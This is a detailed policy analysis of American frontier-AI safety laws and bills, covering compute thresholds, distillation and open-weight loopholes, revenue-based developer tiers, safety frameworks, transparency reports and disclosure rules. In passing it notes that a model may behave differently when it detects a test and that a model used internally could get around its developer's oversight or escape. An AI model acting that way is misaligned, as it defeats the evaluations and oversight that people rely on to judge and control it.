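A model that matches last year's best systems but took only 10^25 operations to train is not a frontier model under any of the enacted laws. If all of a developer's models are like this, the laws do not require it to publish a safety framework or report incidents.

It is harder to tell whether the laws cover distilled models. If a company spends 3 × 10^26 operations on a teacher model and 2 × 10^25 on a student, the state laws do not explicitly add the teacher's total to the student's. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, warns that developers could use distillation to bypass SB 53 and suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute.

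The loophole is narrower when one company trains both the teacher and the student. Training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer, so it must still address the teacher's risks, but it does not have to publish a transparency report for the student, even if the student is the only version the public can use. A rival that trains a student on outputs collected from someone else's teacher has no duties, because it has never trained a frontier model.

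Counting the teacher's compute would create other problems. The rival may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher. The law would also need to distinguish deliberate imitation from ordinary training, because so much text on the internet now comes from AI models that nearly every new model learns partly from the outputs of older ones.

Open-weight models raise a different problem, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a version of Qwen whose training compute was already over the threshold, the cumulative total would be over it too. Airbnb might then technically be a frontier developer, although it only wanted a better customer-service assistant. It might not know that it had crossed the threshold,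 since Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute.

Airbnb has a good argument that it is not a frontier developer under SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use," enough computing power to meet the threshold. This most naturally means that the person's own compute must meet the threshold, and Airbnb's would fall far short. An opponent could reply that the same sentence refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original training run. No court has decided the question.

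If Airbnb's reading is right, nobody has clear responsibility for a modified model. Alibaba would be responsible for the version it released, but a small company could remove the safety training and release the result without publishing anything. Curl proposes counting the cumulative compute but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. The definition would also cover companies such as the coding-tool maker Cursor if they built on a large enough open model.

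A model that its developer never releases can still be a frontier model in all three states, because the definition depends on training. The FRONTIER Act differs slightly, defining a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A company that used an unreleased model to write its commercial software would probably meet that test. A finished model that sat unused on a server might not, although someone could still steal its weights.

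### Why legislators chose compute

A company has to know its computing budget before it starts training a model, so it can tell in advance whether the law will apply. The model's abilities can't be tested that early. Knowing early matters because some of the greatest dangers, such as theft of the weights or loss of control, can arise before release.

Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. Epoch AI used this pattern to estimate the training compute of models whose developers had not disclosed it. It fitted a curve to the benchmark scores of models with known compute, then used the curve to estimate compute from the other models' scores. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is a strong relationship, given that training compute varies by factors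 of thousands, but Epoch AI had to leave out older, less efficient models to obtain it.

A high threshold also exempts universities and start-ups, which cannot afford to train models above it. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment from the Institute for Law & AI, supports thresholds because they help keep rules proportionate and narrow, but warns that fixed numbers are "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete".

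Outsiders have more trouble measuring compute than companies do. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. An Epoch AI list from mid-2025 had put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, with low confidence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI may have revised its figures in between, but an average-sized error in the GPT-4.5 estimate would be enough to move it across the 10^26 threshold.

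Under the state laws, a transparency report must list the languages a model supports but need not disclose its training compute. An attorney general who suspected that a company was wrongly treating itself as exempt would have to investigate or sue to get that figure.

### How quickly the threshold is aging

The threshold of 10^26 operations was well above the compute used to train any model in use when President Biden's order introduced it in October 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, then the leading model, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26. At that time, the compute of the largest training runs was growing about 4.6-fold a year. If that rate continued, the largest run in early 2027 would take about 10^28 operations, a hundred times the threshold.

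A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (plausibly between 10 and 80) and more than 200 by 2030. In these figures, a base model and its later versions count as one. A legal count could be higher because developers must also publish transparency reports for substantially modified versions.

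In May 2026, CSIS reported three models above 10^26 operations, far fewer than Epoch AI had projected. This is weak evidence that growth has slowed, because the count includes only models whose compute can be estimated, and leading companies publish little of the information needed. Epoch AI could give no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it believed that both had taken more than 10^25 operations. The true number of models above 10^26 is almost certainly higher than three.

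While the largest models grow, older abilities take less compute to reproduce. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth of the threshold. Large-scale reinforcement learning and distillation became common after the study period, so the estimate may understate the current pace.

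The two trends weaken the threshold in different ways. As spending grows, the threshold covers models that are no longer near the frontier, which adds paperwork but does little harm. Falling costs are more serious, because they put dangerous abilities within reach of developers that the laws do not cover. If 10^26 operations are enough to produce a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, 10^25 will probably be enough a few years later.

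Training compute also leaves out the operations a model performs when it answers. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before responding, so users can get better results by giving them more time. Someone could therefore make a model below the threshold more dangerous without further training.

The laws also leave out specialized models. A system trained only on genetic sequences is not a foundation model, so it would fall outside the laws at any size. In practice, such systems are also much smaller than the models the laws cover. In mid-2025, Epoch AI searched for publicly disclosed biology, audio and game-playing models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. This supports Governor Newsom's complaint that a compute threshold misses smaller, specialized models.

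### Who can change the threshold

Only the legislature can change California's threshold. The California Department of Technology's yearly recommendations cover the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The department accepted public comments until June 2026, and its first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027. The statute lets the department only advise, although Curl describes it as able to update the definition. The bill as it stood in July 2025 would have let the attorney general revise the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the legislature removed that power before passing the law.

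SB 53 lists criteria for the department to consider, and several favor a definition based on compute. The department should prefer a definition that is simple to use and that a company can apply before training, which makes a pure capability test unlikely. It should also prefer one that outsiders can verify, but they can't easily verify compute unless companies have to disclose it. The department must also follow any federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow, so a change in the federal definition could lead California to change its own.

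New York's new AI office has less certain authority to change the threshold. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists updating definitions among the office's tasks. But the RAISE Act only authorizes the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions" of the law, and the figure of 10^26 is one of those provisions. The office could probably make a valid rule on how to count reinforcement learning, but a rule replacing 10^26 with 10^25 would invite a lawsuit that the office would have a good chance of losing. Without such a rule, it can only recommend a new figure in its annual report, as the Illinois agency can.

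The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would let federal officials raise the threshold but not lower it. An under secretary of commerce would review the threshold at least every two years and publish the reasons for any decision. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

The bill's instructions for that review conflict with its limit on how low the threshold can go. The under secretary must aim to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not, considering "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". As efficiency improves, developers need less compute to make a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But if officials found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help to make weapons, they would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover them.

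Under the restriction, small developers could invest without worrying that an official might suddenly bring them under the law, and Congress would keep control over any expansion. But setting the threshold too high is a worse mistake than setting it too low, because nobody would have to look for the danger, whereas a low threshold would make some companies write unnecessary reports.

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It is also more flexible, because officials can designate smaller models that pose comparable risks.

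| Text | Compute threshold | Other ways to define a covered model | Who could change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 | Must also cost over $100 million; separate rule for fine-tuning | A state agency, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | More than 10^26 | Must also cost over $100 million; separate rule for distillation | The legislature |
| SB 53, final RAISE Act and SB 315 | More than 10^26 | None | The legislature, with advice from state agencies |
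| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | None | The Commerce Department, upward only; otherwise Congress |
| EU AI Act, heaviest duties | 10^25 | Officials can designate smaller models | The European Commission |

### Alternatives to a fixed number

The most direct alternative is to cover models based on what they can do. Testers could check whether a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen or break into a well-defended network. Such a rule would treat cheap, distilled and specialized models the same as large ones.

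But someone would have to test every model that might qualify, including thousands of small ones, and could test each one only after its developer had trained it. Results also depend on the tester's skill, the tools available to the model and whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. If each company ran its own tests, the least careful companies would be the most likely to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

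The state laws already consider capability, but only after compute has determined which companies must look for dangerous abilities. A large frontier developer must explain how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and its own tests then determine what precautions it takes. This approach works as long as dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models.

Rules could also apply to the developer as a whole. A company that spends billions of dollars on AI would then have to manage the risks of all its models, including distilled ones, and could not avoid the rules by keeping each training run just below the threshold. Curl's proposal for open-weight models partly takes this approach. But the law would still not cover a small company that cheaply copied a dangerous model.

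A threshold could instead move with the industry, for example by covering every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest one. In the middle scenario of Epoch AI's projections, about 11 notable models released in 2030 would qualify, compared with more than 200 above 10^26 operations by the start of that year. The number would stay manageable, but a company could not easily tell in advance whether it was covered, because rivals keep their training runs secret. As the threshold rose, it would also exclude more models that had once counted as dangerous.

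Giving officials a power like the EU's to designate individual models would fix the worst gap with the least change. Most companies could still tell in advance from their compute whether they were covered, and officials could add a smaller model once there was evidence that it was dangerous. CSIS suggests that Michigan consider this in place of its $5 million test. The main weakness is that officials might designate a model only after its weights were public, when they could impose duties on its developer but could not recall the copies.

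## Which companies are covered

Any company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer under the three state laws, whatever its size. Its revenue determines whether it has a few light duties or the full set.

### Two tiers in the state laws

California defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

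| Duty | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Basic facts only | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
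| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Register with the state (New York and Illinois) | No | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor every year (Illinois, from 2028) | No | Yes |

The duties of smaller developers are also hard to enforce, because the main fines in all three laws apply only to large developers. The penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, applies only where "a large frontier developer" fails to publish a document or report an incident. A smaller company that concealed a serious incident would break the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under that clause.

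Revenue from any business counts, not just revenue from AI. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model to run its warehouses would be a large developer even if it never sold access to the model. Money from investors is not revenue, so a start-up that raised $10 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lower tier.

The test uses the previous calendar year, which gives fast-growing companies extra time. A company that earned $480 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would have only the lighter duties until 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises companies approaching the thresholds to start preparing well before crossing them.

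An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. This stops a rich company from escaping the heavier duties by moving its training into a small subsidiary. None of the three laws defines control. A majority owner clearly has it, but a technology company that owns 30% of a start-up and supplies all its computing power might not.

California legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet objections from its opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). New York's June 2025 text instead applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Hochul then persuaded the legislature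 to replace this spending test with California's revenue test, the National Law Review reports.

### Territory and universities

New York's law covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or runs it at least partly in the state. A model trained in Texas and sold nationwide meets this test because New Yorkers can use it. A model that a company trains and uses only in its Texas offices does not, though it arguably would if one employee in Manhattan started using it.

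California's law has no such limit, and Gluck notes that Governor Newsom presented it as a blueprint beyond the state's borders. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* suggests that New York's wording could help its law survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade. California has less need of that protection because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there.

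It is less clear whether the Illinois law covers only companies with activity in the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted version of SB 315, limits the duty to register with the words "in whole or in part in this State", but it has no general clause like New York's. Latham & Watkins nevertheless treats activity in Illinois as a condition for the whole law. A court would probably agree, because courts usually presume that a state's laws don't apply outside its borders unless the legislature has made clear that they do.

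New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, but only "to the extent" they are doing academic research on AI models. A university that trained a model for research and then sold access to businesses would probably lose the exemption for the sales. A university in another state gets no exemption, even if people in New York use its model. The law separately exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium of research institutions that share computing power.

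Neither California nor Illinois exempts universities. Illinois's definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies, so its law probably excludes public universities but not private ones. Northwestern and Stanford each take in far more than $500 million a year, so either would be a large frontier developer if it qualified as a frontier developer. For now this is mostly theoretical, because few universities could afford to train a frontier model.

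### The federal tiers

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, would have excluded some companies that the states cover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the draft required more than $50 million in revenue even for an ordinary frontier developer. A company below that figure would have had no duty to report an incident, however powerful its model.

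The FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced in July, dropped that requirement and created three tiers. Each higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports, incident reports |
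| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization |

A company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier. The revenue thresholds cover three years, so $50 million amounts to less than $17 million a year, and the states' threshold is thirty times as high. The bill would apply the tests on the first day of every month, and a company that newly qualified as large would have at least 90 days to publish its framework.

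AI spending is money spent on the "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation" of AI. It includes salaries and chips, and it is not limited to frontier models, so a carmaker would count its research on self-driving software. The list does not include the cost of answering customers' questions. If a company built a $4 billion data center and used half for training and half for serving customers, it would presumably count $2 billion. Outsiders would find it hard to check that split.

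The U.S. House bill's definition of an affiliate appears to contain a mistake. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", whereas the state laws cover control "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the House definition would make a parent company an affiliate of an AI developer it owned through a holding company, but not of one it owned outright. The sponsors can hardly have intended this, and a committee could fix it with a few words.

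### Three invented companies

Suppose three companies have each trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on the computing:

- Alder sells a popular writing assistant. It earned $600 million last year and has spent $800 million on AI over 36 months.
- Birch began selling its model last year and earned $60 million, its first revenue. It has spent $3 billion on AI over 36 months.
- Cedar is a research company with no revenue. It has also spent $3 billion.

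| Company | Three state laws | RAISE Act, June 2025 | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Large | Large | Large | Lowest tier |
| Birch | Lower tier | Large | Lower tier | Large |
| Cedar | Lower tier | Large | Not covered | Lowest tier |

Alder easily passes the revenue test in every text, but its spending is $200 million short of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If the federal bill replaced the state laws, Alder would no longer have to publish a safety framework, and Birch would have to start publishing one.

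Cedar avoids the heavier duties under all the current texts, although it has spent as much as Birch and its model may be just as capable. Under the FRONTIER Act, Cedar would become a large developer once it had about $50 million in sales, even though those sales would not make its model any more dangerous to store or to use inside the company. New York's original test, which ignored revenue, is the only one in the table that makes Cedar a large developer.

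### The companies likely to be covered

There is no official list of covered companies yet. New York and Illinois will each publish the names of the large frontier developers that register with them, and Illinois will require registration from 1 January 2027. Until then, readers have to infer each company's tier from estimates of its training compute and from what it is known to earn and spend.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI are almost certainly large frontier developers in all three states. Epoch AI estimates that models from OpenAI and xAI exceed the compute threshold and, more speculatively, that one from Anthropic does too. Google discloses less, but its leading models compete with those of the other three companies. Including affiliates, all four have annual revenue far above $500 million. The affiliate rule matters for xAI because Elon Musk also controls SpaceX, so SpaceX's revenue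 counts.

The same four would probably be very large developers under the FRONTIER Act. None of them publishes a figure that matches the bill's definition of AI spending, but each has had well over $10 billion to spend on AI. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also have more than enough money for the top tier, so their status depends on whether they have trained a frontier model themselves.

Companies in the lower tiers are harder to name. The French developer Mistral could be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act if it has trained a frontier model, because it has paying customers and has raised more than $1 billion. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, resembles Cedar. It raised billions of dollars while planning to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system. If it has begun to train a frontier model and still has no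 revenue, it has only the lighter duties.

Many writers use "frontier" loosely, so lists of frontier companies in other documents can mislead. The California Assembly committee's analysis, for example, lists DeepSeek's R1 as a frontier model alongside models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3, is far below the compute threshold.

### Foreign developers and open-weight models

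A foreign company has the same duties as an American one if a state law covers its model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world. Alibaba, for example, earns far more than $500 million a year, so it would be a large frontier developer if one of its Qwen models passed the compute threshold.

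Developers of open-weight models cannot easily avoid a state's law by leaving the state. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can block users in New York, but publishing a model's weights makes it available for "use, modification, copying", which is how the state laws define deployment. Even if the company blocked downloads from New York, someone could copy the files elsewhere and run them in New York, and the model would then be operating in the state.

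State laws may be hard to enforce against foreign developers. An American court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has enough contact with the state, and offering a model for free download may not be enough. Alibaba sells cloud services in the United States, so it has business there to protect. A developer with no American offices, customers or bank accounts could ignore a fine while people in the country kept using its model.

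The FRONTIER Act could unintentionally treat foreign developers more lightly than American ones. It counts only AI spending "in interstate or foreign commerce", and in American law foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries. A Chinese company that paid Chinese engineers to train a model in a Chinese data center could argue that none of this spending counted. If that argument succeeded, the company would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

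### Companies that use other companies' models

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, deploy, license, host or build on other developers' models. This excludes most businesses that use AI, including cloud companies that host models for others. It also excludes a company that connects someone else's model to a power station's controls, though the connection may create most of the danger.

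A practical reason for the exclusion is that the developer knows how it trained the model and can test it before release, while thousands of customers would have to repeat the same work with less information. But the developer may not know what tools a customer has given the model, so its safety framework can address the use of such tools only in general terms.

The laws deal less well with the sale of a model. A company that bought a finished model and its weights, but not the company that trained it, would not be a frontier developer, because it had not trained a model. The seller would still be one in California and New York, where the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. But the seller might no longer control how the buyer stored or used the weights.

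### Is revenue a good test?

The usual argument for sparing smaller companies is that compliance has fixed costs. Suppose a safety framework and the staff to maintain it cost $2 million a year. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 0.4% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million would spend 20%. If the cost drove the smaller company out of the market, the rules would protect the largest developers from competition. The California Assembly committee defends the two tiers on similar grounds in its analysis, arguing that they put the stricter duties on the companies with more resources.

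This argument is weaker for frontier developers than for ordinary small businesses. The computing to train a frontier model can cost about $140 million, so even the smallest company in the lower tier has a great deal of money. The $2 million in the example is less than 2% of that. An exemption is easier to justify for repeated outside audits, which could cost far more, than for a written safety framework.

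Revenue is also a poor sign of danger, because a model can be dangerous before its developer has sold anything. A developer may earn little because it lets anyone download its model for free. A young company may also have less experienced security staff than Google.

Revenue is a practical test because companies already record it and public companies must disclose it. It also gives a rough idea of how many people use a company's products, and so of how far a failure could spread. Spending on AI is a better guide to what a model can do, but the FRONTIER Act weakens its spending test by adding a revenue requirement. A rule covering companies with either high revenue or high AI spending would include Alder, Birch and Cedar but still exempt developers with neither.

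California may soon consider such a change. The Department of Technology's first recommendations, due in January, must cover whether to update the definition of a large frontier developer so that it applies to "well-resourced" developers. A company with $3 billion from investors is well resourced by any ordinary meaning, so the department would have good reason to recommend a test that includes spending or funding. In contrast, the FRONTIER Act prohibits lowering the revenue and spending thresholds as well as the compute threshold, and federal officials could not drop the revenue test without a new law.

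## Safety frameworks: publishing one, following it and doing enough

Under the three state laws, a large frontier developer's main duty is to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which contains its written protocols for dealing with catastrophic risk. The developer writes the framework itself, and no state official has to approve it.

### Four kinds of legal demand

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. A law could demand four things of the company:

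- It must disclose what it is doing about the danger, for example by publishing a summary of the tests and its safeguards.
- It must follow its own published rules. If its framework promises a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, the filter has to be running.
- It must do enough to reduce the risk. If users can easily get around the filter, the company has to build a better one, whatever its framework promised.
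- It must hold the model back if the remaining risk is too great.

| Text | Disclose | Follow its own rules | Do enough | Hold back a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, final RAISE Act and SB 315 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Licensed verifiers judge it, for very large developers | Only under an emergency order |
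| AI Risk Evaluation Act | To the government | No | No | Until it has gone through federal testing |
| Seoul commitments | Promised | Promised | Promised | Promised |

On this scale, the outline of the SAFE AI Act is close to the FRONTIER Act.

The enacted laws require companies to follow their safety frameworks as well as disclose them. But this gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to breach.

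### What a framework must contain

California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten matters. New York lists the same matters but uses "handles" instead of "approaches". Gluck suggests that "handles" may signal a slightly stronger expectation that companies carry out their plans, though the change may have no practical effect. Illinois also follows California closely here.

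The most important item is the set of thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A precise threshold might be that the model can help someone with one year of university biology produce a known pathogen. A vague one might be that it gives "significant help" with biological weapons, which leaves the company to decide later what is significant. SB 53 allows either. Gluck notes that neither California nor New York requires any specific test, so it is unclear how much testing is enough to comply.

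The company must then explain in its framework what safeguards it applies when a model reaches a threshold. These could include training the model to refuse certain requests, checking who its users are, or limiting access to a few customers. The company must also describe how it reviews the "adequacy" of its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company. The law defines neither word. A company could read "extensively" to exclude a month of experiments by one research team, although a dangerous model could escape in that time.

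Another item covers the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. SB 53 does not require a company to hire any, so a framework that said the company uses outside testers only in exceptional cases would probably comply.

The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from people who might alter or copy them, including its own staff. This requirement doesn't mention training methods, which might help a rival or a hostile government build a similar model. It also leaves out weights the company has already published, since there is nothing left to protect.

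The item on internal governance covers how the company ensures that its staff carry out the framework. A good answer would name an executive with the power to delay a release and explain who can overrule that person, but a company does not have to give anyone that power.

A separate item in SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. This is one of the more forward-looking parts of SB 53, because companies now use their strongest models for research long before release.

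The remaining three items are how the company uses national and international standards, how it responds to critical safety incidents, and how it updates the framework. The last includes how the company decides that it has modified a model enough to need a new transparency report, so the company helps set the limits of its own duty to disclose.

Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose a company's framework promises two weeks of outside testing before each release. On a Monday the company cuts this to two days, and that Friday it releases a model. The public might not learn of the change until almost four weeks after the release. SB 53 does not settle whether the company was still bound by the published version when it released the model. The state could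 argue that it was, and this is the better reading, because otherwise a company could excuse any breach by claiming that it had just changed its rules.

### Transparency reports

A transparency report covers a single frontier model, unlike a framework, which covers all of a company's frontier models. Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish one by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the company's website and a way to contact the company, along with the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A small developer could meet these requirements in one page without mentioning any danger.

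Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework. They can put this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. California also encourages disclosures that match or exceed best industry practice, but New York dropped this language.

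A company can publish the report at the moment of release, so outsiders have no time to object beforehand. The report is more useful afterwards, when researchers can compare the company's results with their own and check whether the company followed its framework.

A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that it uses only internally or shares mainly for evaluation. Large developers send summaries of their assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. Gluck's comparison mistakenly treats the assessments as part of the published report.

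The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would require similar reports in a machine-readable format. Federal officials, rather than each company, would set the criteria for a substantial modification. The bill's definition already includes changes such as adding a new feature or publishing a model's weights, if they make a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A developer could delay publishing the report for a model that it released confidentially for security reasons, but only if it sent the report to the Commerce Department first.

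### False statements and redactions

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban covers interviews, blog posts and testimony as well as official reports. A company would probably break the law if its chief executive told a conference that a model could not help make weapons when the company's own tests had shown that it could.

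An exception covers statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed the claim but neglected to read the test results would meet only the first condition.

The FRONTIER Act's ban is much narrower, covering only statements in a transparency report that the developer knows are inaccurate or give a false impression. It would not cover the conference speech or, on a literal reading, a lie in the framework itself. If the federal bill replaced the state laws, the narrower ban would be a large loss, because a company's informal claims reach far more people than its system cards do.

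SB 53 also lets companies redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the information itself, and must keep the full version for five years. Some details are reasonable to hide, such as a list of the questions that defeated a model's safeguards, which would help anyone planning an attack.

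The FRONTIER Act would add a company's "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the permitted grounds for redaction. A safety framework mostly describes such mechanisms, so a company could use this phrase to black out most of the document. The company would, however, have to send an unredacted copy to the Commerce Department. Under SB 53, the company keeps the full version and the state has to ask for it. The public might therefore see less under the federal bill than under SB 53, although the government would see more.

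### The stronger standards that California and New York dropped

SB 1047 required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The phrase comes from negligence law and means the care a sensible person would take in the same position. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance", a stricter standard that Senator Wiener dropped in August 2024. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of rivals. A separate provision barred developers from releasing a model if the risk remained unreasonable.

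New York's June 2025 text was shorter. It required large developers to put in place "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk and barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It gave courts much less guidance than SB 1047 on what counted as unreasonable.

California dropped these duties after Governor Newsom's veto message criticized SB 1047's "stringent standards". In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener explained that he built SB 53 on the "trust, but verify" approach of Newsom's expert group. Winshell (2025) writes in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. The two accounts are compatible, because leaving out a general duty of care removed the feature that companies feared most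 and also made the bill easier for a governor to sign.

The 2026 rewrite of New York's RAISE Act removed them. Governor Hochul presented the new version as a common benchmark for New York and California. That gave companies one set of rules to learn, but it also meant New York adopted the lower standard.

The best argument against a duty of reasonable care is that nobody yet knows what it requires of an AI developer. Surgeons can look to long experience and professional guidelines, but a developer deciding whether two weeks of testing for biological risks is enough has little to go on. It might learn the answer only when a court rules against it. Developers of open-weight models also worried about the duty because they could not control what others did with the weights.

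Supporters of SB 1047 replied that negligence law already expects companies to take reasonable care. On this view, the bill would mainly have let the state enforce an existing duty without waiting for a victim to sue. This is a good answer to the claim that the standard was new, though it doesn't make the standard clearer.

Disclosure could gradually clarify what counts as doing enough. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma," in which governments that act early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed. Published frameworks and test results give lawmakers evidence for later rules. After several years, a court could also compare a careless company with its more careful rivals. But these benefits depend on detailed frameworks, and according to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide how much detail is necessary.

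In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged the limits of transparency, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The finding imposes no duty, so the attorney general cannot fine a company for ignoring it.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act would go beyond the state laws in two ways. First, it would set federal minimum requirements for frameworks. An under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to issue the requirements and would review them every year. They could remain procedural, for example by requiring each framework to list its thresholds. They could also require particular tests, or make every large developer adopt a specified threshold for help with pathogens. New York's AI office might be able to set similar requirements through its rule-making power, but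 California has given no agency the power to set the contents of frameworks.

The bill's list of framework contents is slightly weaker than California's. It has no separate item on catastrophic risk from internal use, although it covers the decision to use a model internally. It also has no item on applying safeguards, but a later item mentions reviewing "such mitigation", so one may have been lost during drafting. The federal rules could fill both gaps.

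The second addition is a standard for how much safety is enough. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether they had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and size of both.

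Suppose a new model would bring $200 billion in benefits through cheaper services and faster medical research, but has a 1% chance of helping someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, a little less than the value many federal agencies use, the pandemic would cost $10 trillion, so a 1% chance of it has an expected cost of $100 billion. The benefits are twice as large, so the model passes a cost-benefit test, although its expected death toll is 10,000.

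Now suppose that a $1 billion safeguard would cut the chance of a pandemic to 0.1%.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pandemic | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected cost of the pandemic | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Benefits, less the cost of the safeguard | $200 billion | $199 billion |
| Benefits minus expected cost | $100 billion | $189 billion |

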